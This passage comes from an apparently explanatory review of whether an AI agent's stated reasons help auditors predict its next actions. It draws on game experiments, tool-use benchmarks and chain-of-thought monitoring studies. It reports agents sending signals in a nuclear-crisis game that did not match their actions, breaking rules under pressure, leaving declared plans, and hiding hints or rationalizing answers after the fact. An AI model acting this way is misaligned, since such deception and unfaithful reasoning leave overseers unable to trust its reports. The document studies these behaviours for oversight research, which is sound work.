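Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured how often each agent cooperated after each outcome in these tournaments, which shows how much a rationale could add to prediction. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, Gemini cooperated 99.2% of the time after mutual cooperation and 3.4% of the time after being exploited. A memory-one rule, which predicts the next move from the previous round alone, would be right about 99% and 97% of the time in those situations, so even a perfectly informative rationale could hardly improve on it.

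Claude 3 Haiku, which played in only one tournament, was much harder to predict once cooperation had broken down. It cooperated 62.6% of the time after being exploited, 64.7% after exploiting the other player and 39.7% after mutual defection. A memory-one rule would be right only 60% to 65% of the time in these cases. If Claude's earlier rationales showed which opponents it was inclined to forgive, an auditor could use them to predict these moves much more accurately. Overall accuracy would still improve only slightly, because Claude cooperated in almost 96% of its moves and seldom reached these situations.

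Stated reasons can also explain a move that seems surprising given the history of play. In round 5 of one match, an OpenAI agent wrote that both players had "consistently cooperated" and cooperated again, although its opponent had defected in round 4. An auditor who saw only the moves would probably have predicted retaliation, but one who also read the rationale would have predicted cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros cite the mistake as evidence that the text shaped the move. The rationale would not necessarily help predict round 6, because the agent would receive the correct history again, without its earlier misreading.

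### Views of the opponent that last

One part of a rationale that might still hold in the next round is the agent's view of its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, the study that measured how a model's probabilities changed from sentence to sentence, also followed them across rounds. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube had the model play 30 rounds against each of five kinds of scripted opponent, showing it the ten most recent rounds each time. They interrupted its reasoning to ask what type of opponent it faced and what it would do, then compared the answers before any reasoning with those at the end of the trace:

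| Opponent | Type correct before reasoning | Type correct after | Probability of best move before | Probability of best move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Against the player who always cooperates, the average probability the model gave to the correct player type rose from 65% in the first ten rounds to nearly 100% in the last ten. Its probability of defecting, which scores highest against such a player, rose from 60% to 98%. An auditor who read in round 12 that the opponent always cooperates could reasonably forecast defection for the rest of the match.

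The model's wrong views of its opponent also lasted. When it defected against tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat defected back, and the recent history filled up with mutual defections, which made the opponent look like a player who always defects. The probability the model gave to the right type fell from 56% to 43% over the match, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended with the wrong type, it had reached the right one earlier in the same trace. An auditor therefore has to use the view at the end of the trace, because the model may drop an earlier one.

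A model's rationales help predict its next moves if its view lasts from round to round, but that doesn't make them more informative than its past moves. The prompt in this study described only the game and its recent history, so the model had to form its view again each round. An auditor with the same history would soon notice that mutual defection leads to more mutual defection.

The results for the random and grim opponents further weaken the case for rationales. The model usually failed to identify these opponents, but it still gave the best move a probability of nearly 90% because it tended to defect when unsure. An auditor who had noticed this habit could have predicted most of its moves without knowing what it thought of the opponent.

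Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found omissions in the traces. They translated the model's internal activity into the words it seemed closest to producing. Words related to being exploited appeared in this readout but never in the trace in 73.9% of rounds, and words about punishment did so in 70.6%. These numbers are easy to overinterpret, because the method recorded the top 20 candidate words at every position in a long text, and a word's appearance on such a list doesn't prove that the idea influenced the move. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a consideration played no part just because the trace doesn't mention it.

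An agent may abandon even an explicitly stated policy by the next round. *From Thought to Action* (Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) presents Reason2Act, a tool that displays agents' reasons beside their moves. The paper gives examples but no measurements, though one example is close to a next-step test. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 2.5 Flash defected in round 1 and gave the standard argument that players should defect in the last round because nothing follows it, therefore also in the second-to-last, and so on back to the start. That argument implies defection in every round, but Gemini cooperated in rounds 2 and 3, by then reasoning that its opponent might be playing tit-for-tat or grim. A reader who used the round 1 argument to predict those two moves would have been wrong both times.

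### From a belief to a move

An auditor who knows what an agent expects its opponent to do still has to predict the agent's own move. Economists usually assume the agent will choose its best response, the move with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Suppose move A earns the agent 8 points if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while move B earns 4 points if the opponent plays A and 6 if the opponent plays B. If the agent believes there is a 70% chance that the opponent will play A, its expected payoff is 6.2 points from A and 4.6 from B, so its best response is A.

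Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested how well this assumption holds for Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- repeated two-player games with two moves, against an opponent with a fixed strategy
- a simplified three-player poker
- The Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word, everyone gives a one-word clue, and the group votes on who doesn't know it

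The researchers asked the models directly about whatever was hidden, such as the opponent's strategy or cards. They also trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to extract the same information from the models' internal activations. The information from the activations was more accurate than the models' answers in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the activations.

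The stated beliefs are not quite rationales, because in the repeated games the models gave their moves as single letters and answered the question about the opponent separately. But they show how much a rationale containing the same belief could help a forecaster, and the results are discouraging. A best response to the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time, and stated beliefs showed the same pattern.

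The 95% figure overstates the problem, because a model loses a little whenever it gives the inferior move any probability. A better measure is the share of the possible gain over choosing at random that each model achieved, which was only 34% for Llama 3.1 70B. An auditor who read an accurate belief and assumed the model would make the best response to it would often be too confident.

Part of the gap came from a preference for the label A, which rationales are unlikely to mention. The models often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B. The preference followed the letter when the researchers rearranged the labels. An auditor can learn this kind of bias from the agent's moves and correct for it, as with Haiku's caution at poker. This may help the auditor more than knowing the agent's beliefs.

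Beliefs also became less responsive to new evidence over time. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that probability theory prescribes. In the repeated games, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial level by round 10 for internal beliefs, and the changes in belief became too small. An agent's view of its opponent is therefore likely to lag behind the opponent's behavior late in a long match.

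Putting a belief into words can change how an agent plays. When the researchers added the internal belief to the prompt, the models' choices shifted substantially, although their payoffs didn't consistently improve. If an auditor requires an agent to state its beliefs before each move, the agent may therefore behave differently than it did in the old logs.

These were fairly small open models. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two moves but reopened in games with three. Okcu and colleagues' grid-world agents also showed a gap between belief and action.

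### Public signals and private reasons in a nuclear crisis

In the dilemma and poker games, only the researchers read the agents' reasons. But some of the text in a log is written for other players. A clue in The Chameleon has to convince the players who know the secret word without revealing it to the one who doesn't, and the messages in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games were often sales pitches. Auditors shouldn't treat such messages as explanations, because they are moves in the game.

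Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, recorded both kinds of text in the same game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with 329 turns in all. They chose from 30 actions, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. On every turn each agent produced several pieces of text:

| Text | Who could read it | When the agent produced it |
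|---|---|---|
| Reflection on the situation, itself and its opponent | Only the researcher | Before the action |
| Forecast of the opponent's next action | Only the researcher | Before the action |
| Signal saying what it intended to do | The opponent, from the next turn | Before the action |
| Private rationale | Only the researcher | In the same response as the action |

Both sides acted at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until afterward, so a false signal couldn't mislead the opponent about the current turn. It could only damage or build the sender's reputation for later turns. An auditor who can read the signal immediately is in a better position than the opponent.

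Payne gave each action a hidden score, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, and counted a signal as matched if the action was within 50 points of it. The same scale measured the agents' forecasts of their opponents:

| Model | Action matched signal | Action was higher | Action was lower | Forecasts of opponent within 50 points | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
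| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 66% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 51% | 149 points |

As with Haiku's caution, the direction of the errors matters. Claude went beyond its signal more often than it fell short, and GPT-5.2 did the opposite, so an auditor could forecast actions slightly above Claude's signals and slightly below GPT-5.2's. Gemini missed in both directions about equally often, so an auditor could only be less confident in forecasts of its actions.

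Claude is the only model for which Payne reports how often actions matched signals at different stakes. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the actions scored below 200, 27% when they scored between 200 and 500, and 40% when they scored above 500. Its actions exceeded its signals 70% of the time in the middle group and 60% in the upper group. Payne calls this cunning and says Claude built trust when little was at stake, then exploited it later.

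The uneven spacing of the scores is a more mundane explanation for part of the pattern. Economic sanctions score 20 and artillery exchanges 60, so an agent that announces the first and carries out the second still counts as keeping its word. Between 250 and 950, neighboring actions are at least 100 points apart, so acting even one step away from the announcement counts as a mismatch. If Payne used the same tolerance at every level, it was easier for agents to count as honest at low stakes.

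The breakdown also appears to group turns by the action taken, so a group of very aggressive actions will contain many that exceeded their signals, and any high signal followed by a mild action falls into the low group. An auditor needs to group turns by signal instead and count how often the action went further.

Accidents also complicate the comparison, because in nuclear turns the software sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. In one match, GPT-5.2 signaled an action scored at 725 and chose it, but an accident raised the action to 1,000. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 appearing to exploit its reputation for restraint, yet an auditor who believed the signal would have predicted its choice correctly. To measure honesty, an auditor has to compare signals with the actions agents chose, before any accident changes them.

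### Forecasting an opponent from its record

In these studies, the agents' forecasts of each other come closest to next-step prediction with text. Each agent predicted its opponent's next action from the game history, which included the opponent's earlier signals and actions but not its private reasoning. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate and had almost no overall bias, while GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression.

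We can't tell how much the signals contributed, because Payne didn't ask for forecasts based on actions alone or compare the forecasts with a simple rule such as "the opponent will repeat its last action". An auditor running that comparison should keep past actions, public signals and private rationales separate. If signals and rationales are combined, an improvement due to public signals, which the opponent could also read, may be mistaken for insight into the agent's private reasons.

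Forecasts were worst when circumstances changed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, where its actions averaged 78 points and it won no games. When there was a deadline, its actions averaged 200 points and it won 75% of games. On turn 19 of one game with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats and predicted a conventional mobilization, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes.

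Private text gave at most a faint warning of changes like this. On turn 13 of a game between the same two models in the same scenario, GPT-5.2 wrote that "existential framing and time pressure" might bias it toward worst-case interpretations. That suggests the deadline could affect its choices, but it isn't a plan, and anyone who had read the scenario already knew about the deadline. GPT-5.2 gave explicit reasons only on the turn when it acted. On the last turn of another game, it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and used a nuclear weapon. An auditor could have used that statement to predict only the action on the same turn.

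An agent has one less motive to deceive in its private reasons, since no opponent reads them, but it can still be wrong about itself. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait", but Payne doubts that its erratic play was so calculated. If an agent says it is being unpredictable and half its actions depart from its signals, an auditor should spread the forecast over more actions, whether or not the unpredictability is deliberate.

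### Threats, and a test the logs already allow

The crisis games also contain many statements about future moves. Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do X, I will do Y"). GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of the threats.

That figure describes the opponents' behavior. To learn whether a threat helps predict the behavior of the agent that made it, an auditor would look at the cases where the opponent did what the threat was meant to deter, and count how often the agent then carried it out. Payne judges that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back up its threats, but doesn't give a rate. Some threats would be hard to score. In one game, GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond with "appropriate measures", which could describe almost anything it did next.

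Payne, Wang, and Payne and Alloui-Cros have all made their logs public, so auditors can find out more without running new games. An auditor could start with the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two possible moves, and forecast each move with and without the rationales from earlier rounds.

The crisis logs would allow a different test because the crisis agents saw a history that included their own past signals, whereas the dilemma agents never saw their old rationales. A threat a crisis agent made on one turn could therefore influence what it did on the next.

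## What tool-using tasks have shown

An agent that handles customer complaints or repairs software is usually harder to predict than a poker player, who can only fold, call or raise, because the agent chooses among many tools and fills in the details each time it uses one. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) had fast models guess agents' next actions so that the system could start work on them early. The guesses were right at most 55% of the time in games, online shopping and web search. One reason such guesses fail, according to *Speculate While You Reason* (2026), is that an outside model that sees the same unfinished run may prefer a different tool.

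Tool use follows some patterns. *AutoTool* (2025) predicts an agent's next tool by looking up which tool followed its last two in earlier runs. But stated reasons could improve predictions much more here than in a prisoner's dilemma, where the previous round can predict some agents' moves almost perfectly. The most direct comparison of tool-use logs with and without reasoning uses them to predict whether the agent will succeed at its task, rather than its next action.

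### Predicting success with and without reasoning

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán made this comparison in *Divergent Paths* using the τ²-Bench benchmark. The agent helps a simulated customer with an airline, retail or telecom problem by sending messages and calling the company's software. It succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

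Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking attempted each task 50 times. The comparison covers 37 tasks that it sometimes completed and sometimes failed, and it had four steps:

1. An embedding model turned the text of each action, observation and piece of reasoning into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. The researchers averaged these numbers over all the steps of a run.
3. For each task, simple classifiers learned from two thirds of the runs which averages went with success, then scored the remaining runs.
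4. The researchers repeated the test with the reasoning alone, and with the reasoning added to the actions and observations.

They measured how well the scores separated successful runs from failed ones by AUROC, another name for the AUC used for the bargaining games, on which guessing scores .5. They also ran a version that grouped similar steps into clusters instead of averaging them:

| What the classifiers used | AUROC, averaged steps | AUROC, clustered steps |
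|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | .910 | .916 |
| Reasoning only | .886 | .790 |
| Actions, observations and reasoning | .906 | .852 |

With averaged steps, the reasoning alone predicted success almost as well as the actions and observations did. Adding the reasoning to the actions and observations changed the result by only .004, which is less than the usual variation between parts of the data. In terms of the conditional information defined earlier, these classifiers found almost nothing about success in the reasoning that wasn't already in the rest of the log.

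That makes the reasoning redundant when an auditor has the actions, but not worthless. An auditor without the record of actions could have used the reasoning instead and predicted success nearly as well. The observations were also redundant, since adding them to this model's actions left the score at .910.

Another version replaced each step with the number of its cluster, so a run might read 4, 4, 7, 2. Clusters based on actions and observations scored .916, and adding the reasoning before clustering lowered the score to .852. An agent can make the same tool call after different reasoning, so the extra text may have separated steps that belonged together. But the method also lost information without any reasoning, since actions alone scored .928 and observations alone .929, both slightly higher than the two combined. The drop therefore suggests a problem with this way of processing the text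 more than it suggests that reasoning misleads.

### Why success is a different target from the next action

The classifiers' input was the whole run, including the actions that followed each piece of reasoning. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight. At step 5 the agent looks up the fare and writes, "If this fare is non-refundable, I will offer a travel credit." At step 6 it offers the credit. The full log contains the offer, so the earlier remark adds nothing to a prediction of success. The remark would have been very useful to an auditor trying to predict step 6.

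Gill and colleagues also predicted success from unfinished runs, using only actions and observations. With a minimum confidence of 90%, their model made early predictions for 45% of the customer-service runs, and 84% of those predictions were correct. They did not test whether including the agents' reasoning would have allowed earlier or better predictions, although it would have had the best chance to help in unfinished runs.

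The "actions" in this study included both tool calls and everything the agent wrote to the customer. If the agent explained that a fare was non-refundable, that stated reason counted as behavior. The comparison therefore measures what private reasoning adds to tool calls and public explanations. An auditor who wants a behavior-only baseline would have to remove the explanations from the messages.

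The result comes from one model on one benchmark, and reasoning might add more where actions reveal less. In AgentClinic, another benchmark in the study, an agent plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. In 72% of the scenarios where Qwen had mixed results, removing the tests caused no confirmed drop in its success rate, because it could often reach the diagnosis from its medical knowledge. Even after the researchers excluded those scenarios, actions and observations predicted Qwen's success with a score of .849, lower than in customer service. Reasoning that included the suspected illness early on might have improved these predictions, but the study tested reasoning only on the customer-service tasks.

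Some reasoning may also be redundant because the agent writes it after settling on an action. *ETA* (2026) describes a system that cuts reasoning short once a probe indicates that the next tool call is settled. On τ²-Bench, the system generated 24% fewer tokens (units of text) with no drop in quality. In the prisoner's dilemma traces described earlier, by contrast, the model usually settled on its move only in the last few sentences.

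### Plans that agents declare

Of all the text in a log, a plan should help most with next-step prediction, because it describes later actions. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested how often agents keep to their plans. Each agent first chose one of four planning modes:

- **Predefined:** write every step in advance and follow the list without changing it.
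- **Sequential:** carry out one step at a time and revise the remaining steps as results come in.
- **Hierarchical:** divide the task into subgoals, each with its own steps.
- **Search:** write several alternative plans, try them and choose the best result.

The agent then wrote a plan and started work with the plan in its prompt. It chose its actions one at a time, and nothing in the software made it follow the plan.

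To detect deviations, a rule-based program removed any text that didn't describe an action and matched the remaining steps to what the agent did. A run counted as keeping the plan only if every step that the program could score appeared in the declared order. The agent could take extra actions in between. These are the shares of runs that kept the plan, averaged over three repetitions:

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
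|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Website tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Website tasks (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

Two of the three models followed most of their plans on WebArena, but none did on the other tasks. The plans often looked good. A judge model gave DeepSeek's plans for household chores an average quality score of 2.84 out of 3, yet DeepSeek followed barely a quarter of them.

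The percentages are rough because it is often unclear whether an agent has followed its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.35. The program agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

### What a forecaster can do with a plan

These rates understate how useful plans are for forecasting, because a run fails the test if it misses even one step. Suppose an agent has an 85% chance of carrying out each step in order, independently of the others. It would follow 61% of three-step plans in full, 44% of five-step plans and 32% of seven-step plans. DeepSeek's record on Mind2Web was similar. It followed 73% of plans with fewer than four steps, 39% of those with four or five, and 31% of those with six or seven. An auditor could therefore expect most individual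 steps to happen even when the agent was unlikely to complete the whole plan. DeepSeek did worse than this calculation implies on plans with eight to ten steps, following only 10% of them, compared with about 23% expected for a nine-step plan.

Differences in plan length also make it hard to compare the planning modes. On household chores, Qwen followed 30.5% of its sequential plans and 4.6% of its hierarchical ones, but the hierarchical plans averaged about nine steps, compared with five for the sequential ones.

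An auditor also has to predict when each step will happen. In one household run, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. It went to one countertop, then a second, and then followed the rest of the plan. An auditor working down the list would have predicted six of the seven actions correctly, missing only the visit to the second countertop.

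Another agent planned to heat a tomato in the microwave and then put it in the garbage can. After heating it, the agent spent the next 11 actions opening, closing and using the microwave, checking its inventory and reheating the tomato. It still hadn't gone to the garbage can when the printed record ended. An auditor who trusted the plan could have wrongly predicted the trip to the garbage can 11 times in a row, while one who watched the actions would soon have noticed that the agent was stuck.

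A sensible forecast starts with the agent's plan, tracks which steps the agent has completed, and gives the plan less weight when the agent stalls or gets an unexpected result. Sequential plans need extra caution because the agent is supposed to revise them, and even a good revision makes a forecast based on the old plan wrong.

An auditor also needs to know whether the harness enforces the plan. Oota and colleagues built versions in which the harness sent the agent to each step in the declared order. An auditor can then predict the order of the steps from the plan, but not how many the agent will complete. When DeepSeek had to follow its predefined plans for software repairs, it completed an average of only 1.4 of 4.8 steps within its action limit.

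### When habit predicts better than the plan

Agents also depart from plans that people give them, often in regular ways. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix real software bugs. The standard instructions told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and then validate the patch. The researchers also tried removing, adding or reordering parts of this plan.

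Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, mostly followed the standard order even without a plan. When instructed to patch the code before writing the reproduction test, it still tended to write the test first. An auditor who knew its habits would have predicted this better than one who had read only its instructions. Without a plan, the two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it.

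GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test for easy bugs and followed the plan more closely for hard ones. An auditor could learn this pattern from past runs and use the difficulty of a new bug to decide how far to rely on the plan.

These plans came from the instructions, so they are not the agents' own stated reasons. But the study shows that an auditor should compare a declared plan with the agent's usual routine before crediting the plan for a correct prediction. If the agent always patches after finding the code, a plan to patch doesn't improve the prediction. A plan to do something unusual could improve it a lot, if the agent sometimes follows such plans.

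Agents may also follow their plans less closely as the log grows. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, DeepSeek-V3 followed it more closely, while the other three models followed it about as closely as before. All four models fixed more bugs.

### Gaps within a single step

An agent can write reasoning that implies one action and then immediately take another. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing. They used a model to infer which action each piece of reasoning implied, then compared that action with the correct one and the one the agent took. In 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning implied the correct action more often than the agent took it. With the largest models tested, which have 72 billion parameters, the agent took a wrong action after correct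 reasoning in more than 10% of steps.

The model that inferred the actions could also see the screen, so it may sometimes have worked out the correct action itself from vague reasoning, which would exaggerate the gap. An action also counted as correct only if every detail matched, so some failures were minor for a forecaster. An agent that decided to press a button but tapped the wrong spot would still have done roughly what its reasoning implied.

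*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) classified 108 cases in which phone agents' reasoning and actions disagreed. In 61%, the agent took a different type of action from the one in its reasoning, and in 37% it chose a different target. Mismatches were strongly associated with failure, so an auditor who sees one has reason to expect trouble later in the run, even if the reasoning no longer helps predict the next action.

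### A promise that every agent makes

A statement can help a forecaster only if it differs between runs that turn out differently. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They tested three open models on eight versions of 12 workplace scenarios, each from a different regulated field, for a total of 5,760 runs. Before each scenario, they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The agent then chose from a list of options, and a follow-up message challenged its choice.

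A judge model rated the strength of each agent's stated commitment from 1 to 5. Every run scored 4 or 5, meaning a strong or absolute commitment to the rules. These are the results for agents with the standard persona and memories:

| Model | Average commitment | Broke the rule after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 4.98 | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 6.2% |

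An auditor who always predicted compliance would have been right 94% to 97% of the time without reading any of the commitments. Every agent professed a strong commitment, so knowing that an agent had done so would not have helped the auditor predict whether it would comply.

The average scores varied slightly, and the model with the weakest commitment broke the rules most often. With only three models, the order would match by chance one time in six. About a tenth of GLM's runs must have scored 4 rather than 5, so a better test would check whether those runs broke the rules more often than the rest. Kang and colleagues don't report this and treat the commitments as having no useful variation.

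The promises also did not reflect a change in setup that affected behavior. The standard setup gave each agent memories of resisting pressure and a persona that valued compliance. When the researchers removed both, Gemma's rate of rule-breaking tripled to 8.8%, but the model still professed a strong commitment in every run.

Agents might give more useful answers to more specific questions, such as which rule applies to the current case, what would justify an exception, and what they would do if a manager insisted. Kang and colleagues suggest testing agents' recall of the policy for a particular scenario, but did not try it. An auditor reading existing logs can count how often a statement appears before each outcome. If "I will follow company policy" appears equally often before compliance and violations, the auditor can ignore it when predicting what the agent will do.

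### Where reasoning reveals more than actions

The strongest evidence in favor of reading agents' reasoning comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behavior. These properties can be harmless, such as using a particular hint, or signs of misconduct, such as cheating on a coding task. The study used 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, some of which involved tools.

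*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that in almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning detected these properties much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Exceptions included a test of sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with users too readily, in which the reasoning revealed little.

OpenAI also asked models afterward about their behavior, for example whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. Monitors improved most when they could read the new reasoning the model produced before answering, and less when they saw only the answer. These preliminary results suggest that an auditor who has only a post-hoc justification is missing useful information.

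Most of these evaluations are about what an agent did, or why, during the run that the reasoning comes from, so they are closer to same-step prediction than to next-step prediction. They show that reasoning can contain information missing from the actions, but not that this information helps predict a later action.

### Why the results differ

The OpenAI results and those of Gill and colleagues are compatible because the predictions were about different things. Suppose a company requires a photo before refunding a damaged item. An agent writes, "Policy requires a photo, but this customer is angry, so I will skip it," and approves the refund. The database already shows the refund, so the reasoning adds little to a prediction of whether the task succeeded. But an agent that had forgotten the rule could have taken the same actions, and only the reasoning shows that this one broke it knowingly.

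That sentence is most useful for predicting the next action when the agent faces a choice that its past actions don't cover. If another angry customer asks for an exception, the auditor has some reason to expect a second violation, even if the log contains only one so far. If the agent only has to close the case, its routine probably predicts that well enough.

The amount of past behavior available also matters. The classifiers in *Divergent Paths* learned from about 33 earlier runs of the same task, each labeled as a success or failure. From that many examples, a classifier can learn that a particular tool call usually leads to failure, without any explanation of why. An auditor watching an agent attempt a task for the first time has no such examples and may have to rely more on the agent's reasoning.

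A predictor that averages a long run into one list of numbers can also miss a single revealing sentence, which a language model can pick out and compare with the rules. OpenAI found that monitors improved faster with more time to think when they could see an agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. The .906 in *Divergent Paths* may therefore underestimate what a careful reader could learn from the same traces.

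Direct evidence that private thoughts can improve next-step forecasts comes from people rather than AI agents. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) collected notes on what users were thinking during conversations with AI systems. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 all predicted users' next messages better when given these notes along with the conversation than when given the conversation alone.

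The researchers first removed any thoughts that a judge model rated below 4 out of 5 for quality, so the result applies to informative thoughts, not to everything people wrote. An auditor of agents could use a similar filter, as long as it rates each rationale without seeing the agent's next action. The predictor would then use rationales that state a specific plan or belief, and predict from behavior alone when the agent has written only that it will follow the rules.

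## Rationalization: when the stated reasons did not produce the choice

An agent can state a specific belief or plan that had nothing to do with why it acted. An auditor usually can't spot such a rationalization by reading it, so most tests start from something the researchers already know about the choice, such as a hint they planted.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added a biasing feature to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention the cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions for two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged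 the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young tried each one 5,976 times. These are the results for the five hints that consisted of text:

| What the hint told the model | Times it changed the answer | Share of those in which the reasoning disclosed it |
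|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but these rates depend heavily on how disclosure is tested and scored. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints that changed its answer, almost twice the earlier figure, and Young suspects that more explicit hints are part of the reason. A second way of scoring the same responses raised the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. The 35.5% in the first row is also uncertain, because each model answered each question without a hint only once, and some of those 650 answers might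 have changed even without a hint.

An auditor whose log contains only final answers would miss most mentions of the hint. A keyword search found a mention in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

An agent's failure to mention an influence does less harm to an auditor's predictions if the log records that influence. The stolen key changed the answer in 54% of runs. An auditor who can see the key in the agent's observations, and who knows how often the agent follows such keys, can predict the effect even if the agent doesn't admit using it. The omission is much worse when the auditor has no reason to suspect the influence.

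### Contradictory reasons without a planted hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) looked for rationalization without planting biasing cues in the prompts. It asked 15 models pairs of reversed yes-or-no questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. The correct answer is yes to exactly one question in each pair.

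When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. The reason given in one response was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. By that reasoning, Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, but when asked whether it is, Gemini answered no in 126 of 200 responses. The reason given in one of these was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

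An auditor who believed the first explanation would have predicted yes and been right at most 37% of the time, while one who had noticed that the model tends to answer no on this kind of question would have predicted no and been right 63% of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions and counted a contradiction only when a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean toward yes or no. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on seven pairs (0.14%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on two (0.04%). Such blatant contradictions were rare in the better reasoning models of 2025.

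Faulty recall may explain these contradictions instead. Rewording a question could lead a model to recall different facts, such as a different release date for the same film, and then reason honestly from them. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt that this explains every case, partly because some models kept the same facts and changed only the argument, which happened in a median of 18% of the contradictory pairs. Only the facts changed in a median of 52%, so faulty recall could still explain many cases.

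### Choices that settle before the reasons appear

Researchers can also look for the choice inside the model before it writes any reasons. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small models and four tasks with two possible answers each. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity just before its reasoning began. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning improved accuracy most.

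Cox and colleagues then altered the internal activity to push the model toward the other answer, a technique called steering. The answer often flipped, and the reasoning changed to support the new answer. One model falsely wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same pattern when models decided whether to call a tool, which is closer to the decisions agents make. Their probes predicted the decisions of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B with an AUC above 0.9 before the models wrote their first word of reasoning. Steering at full strength flipped 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the steering direction.

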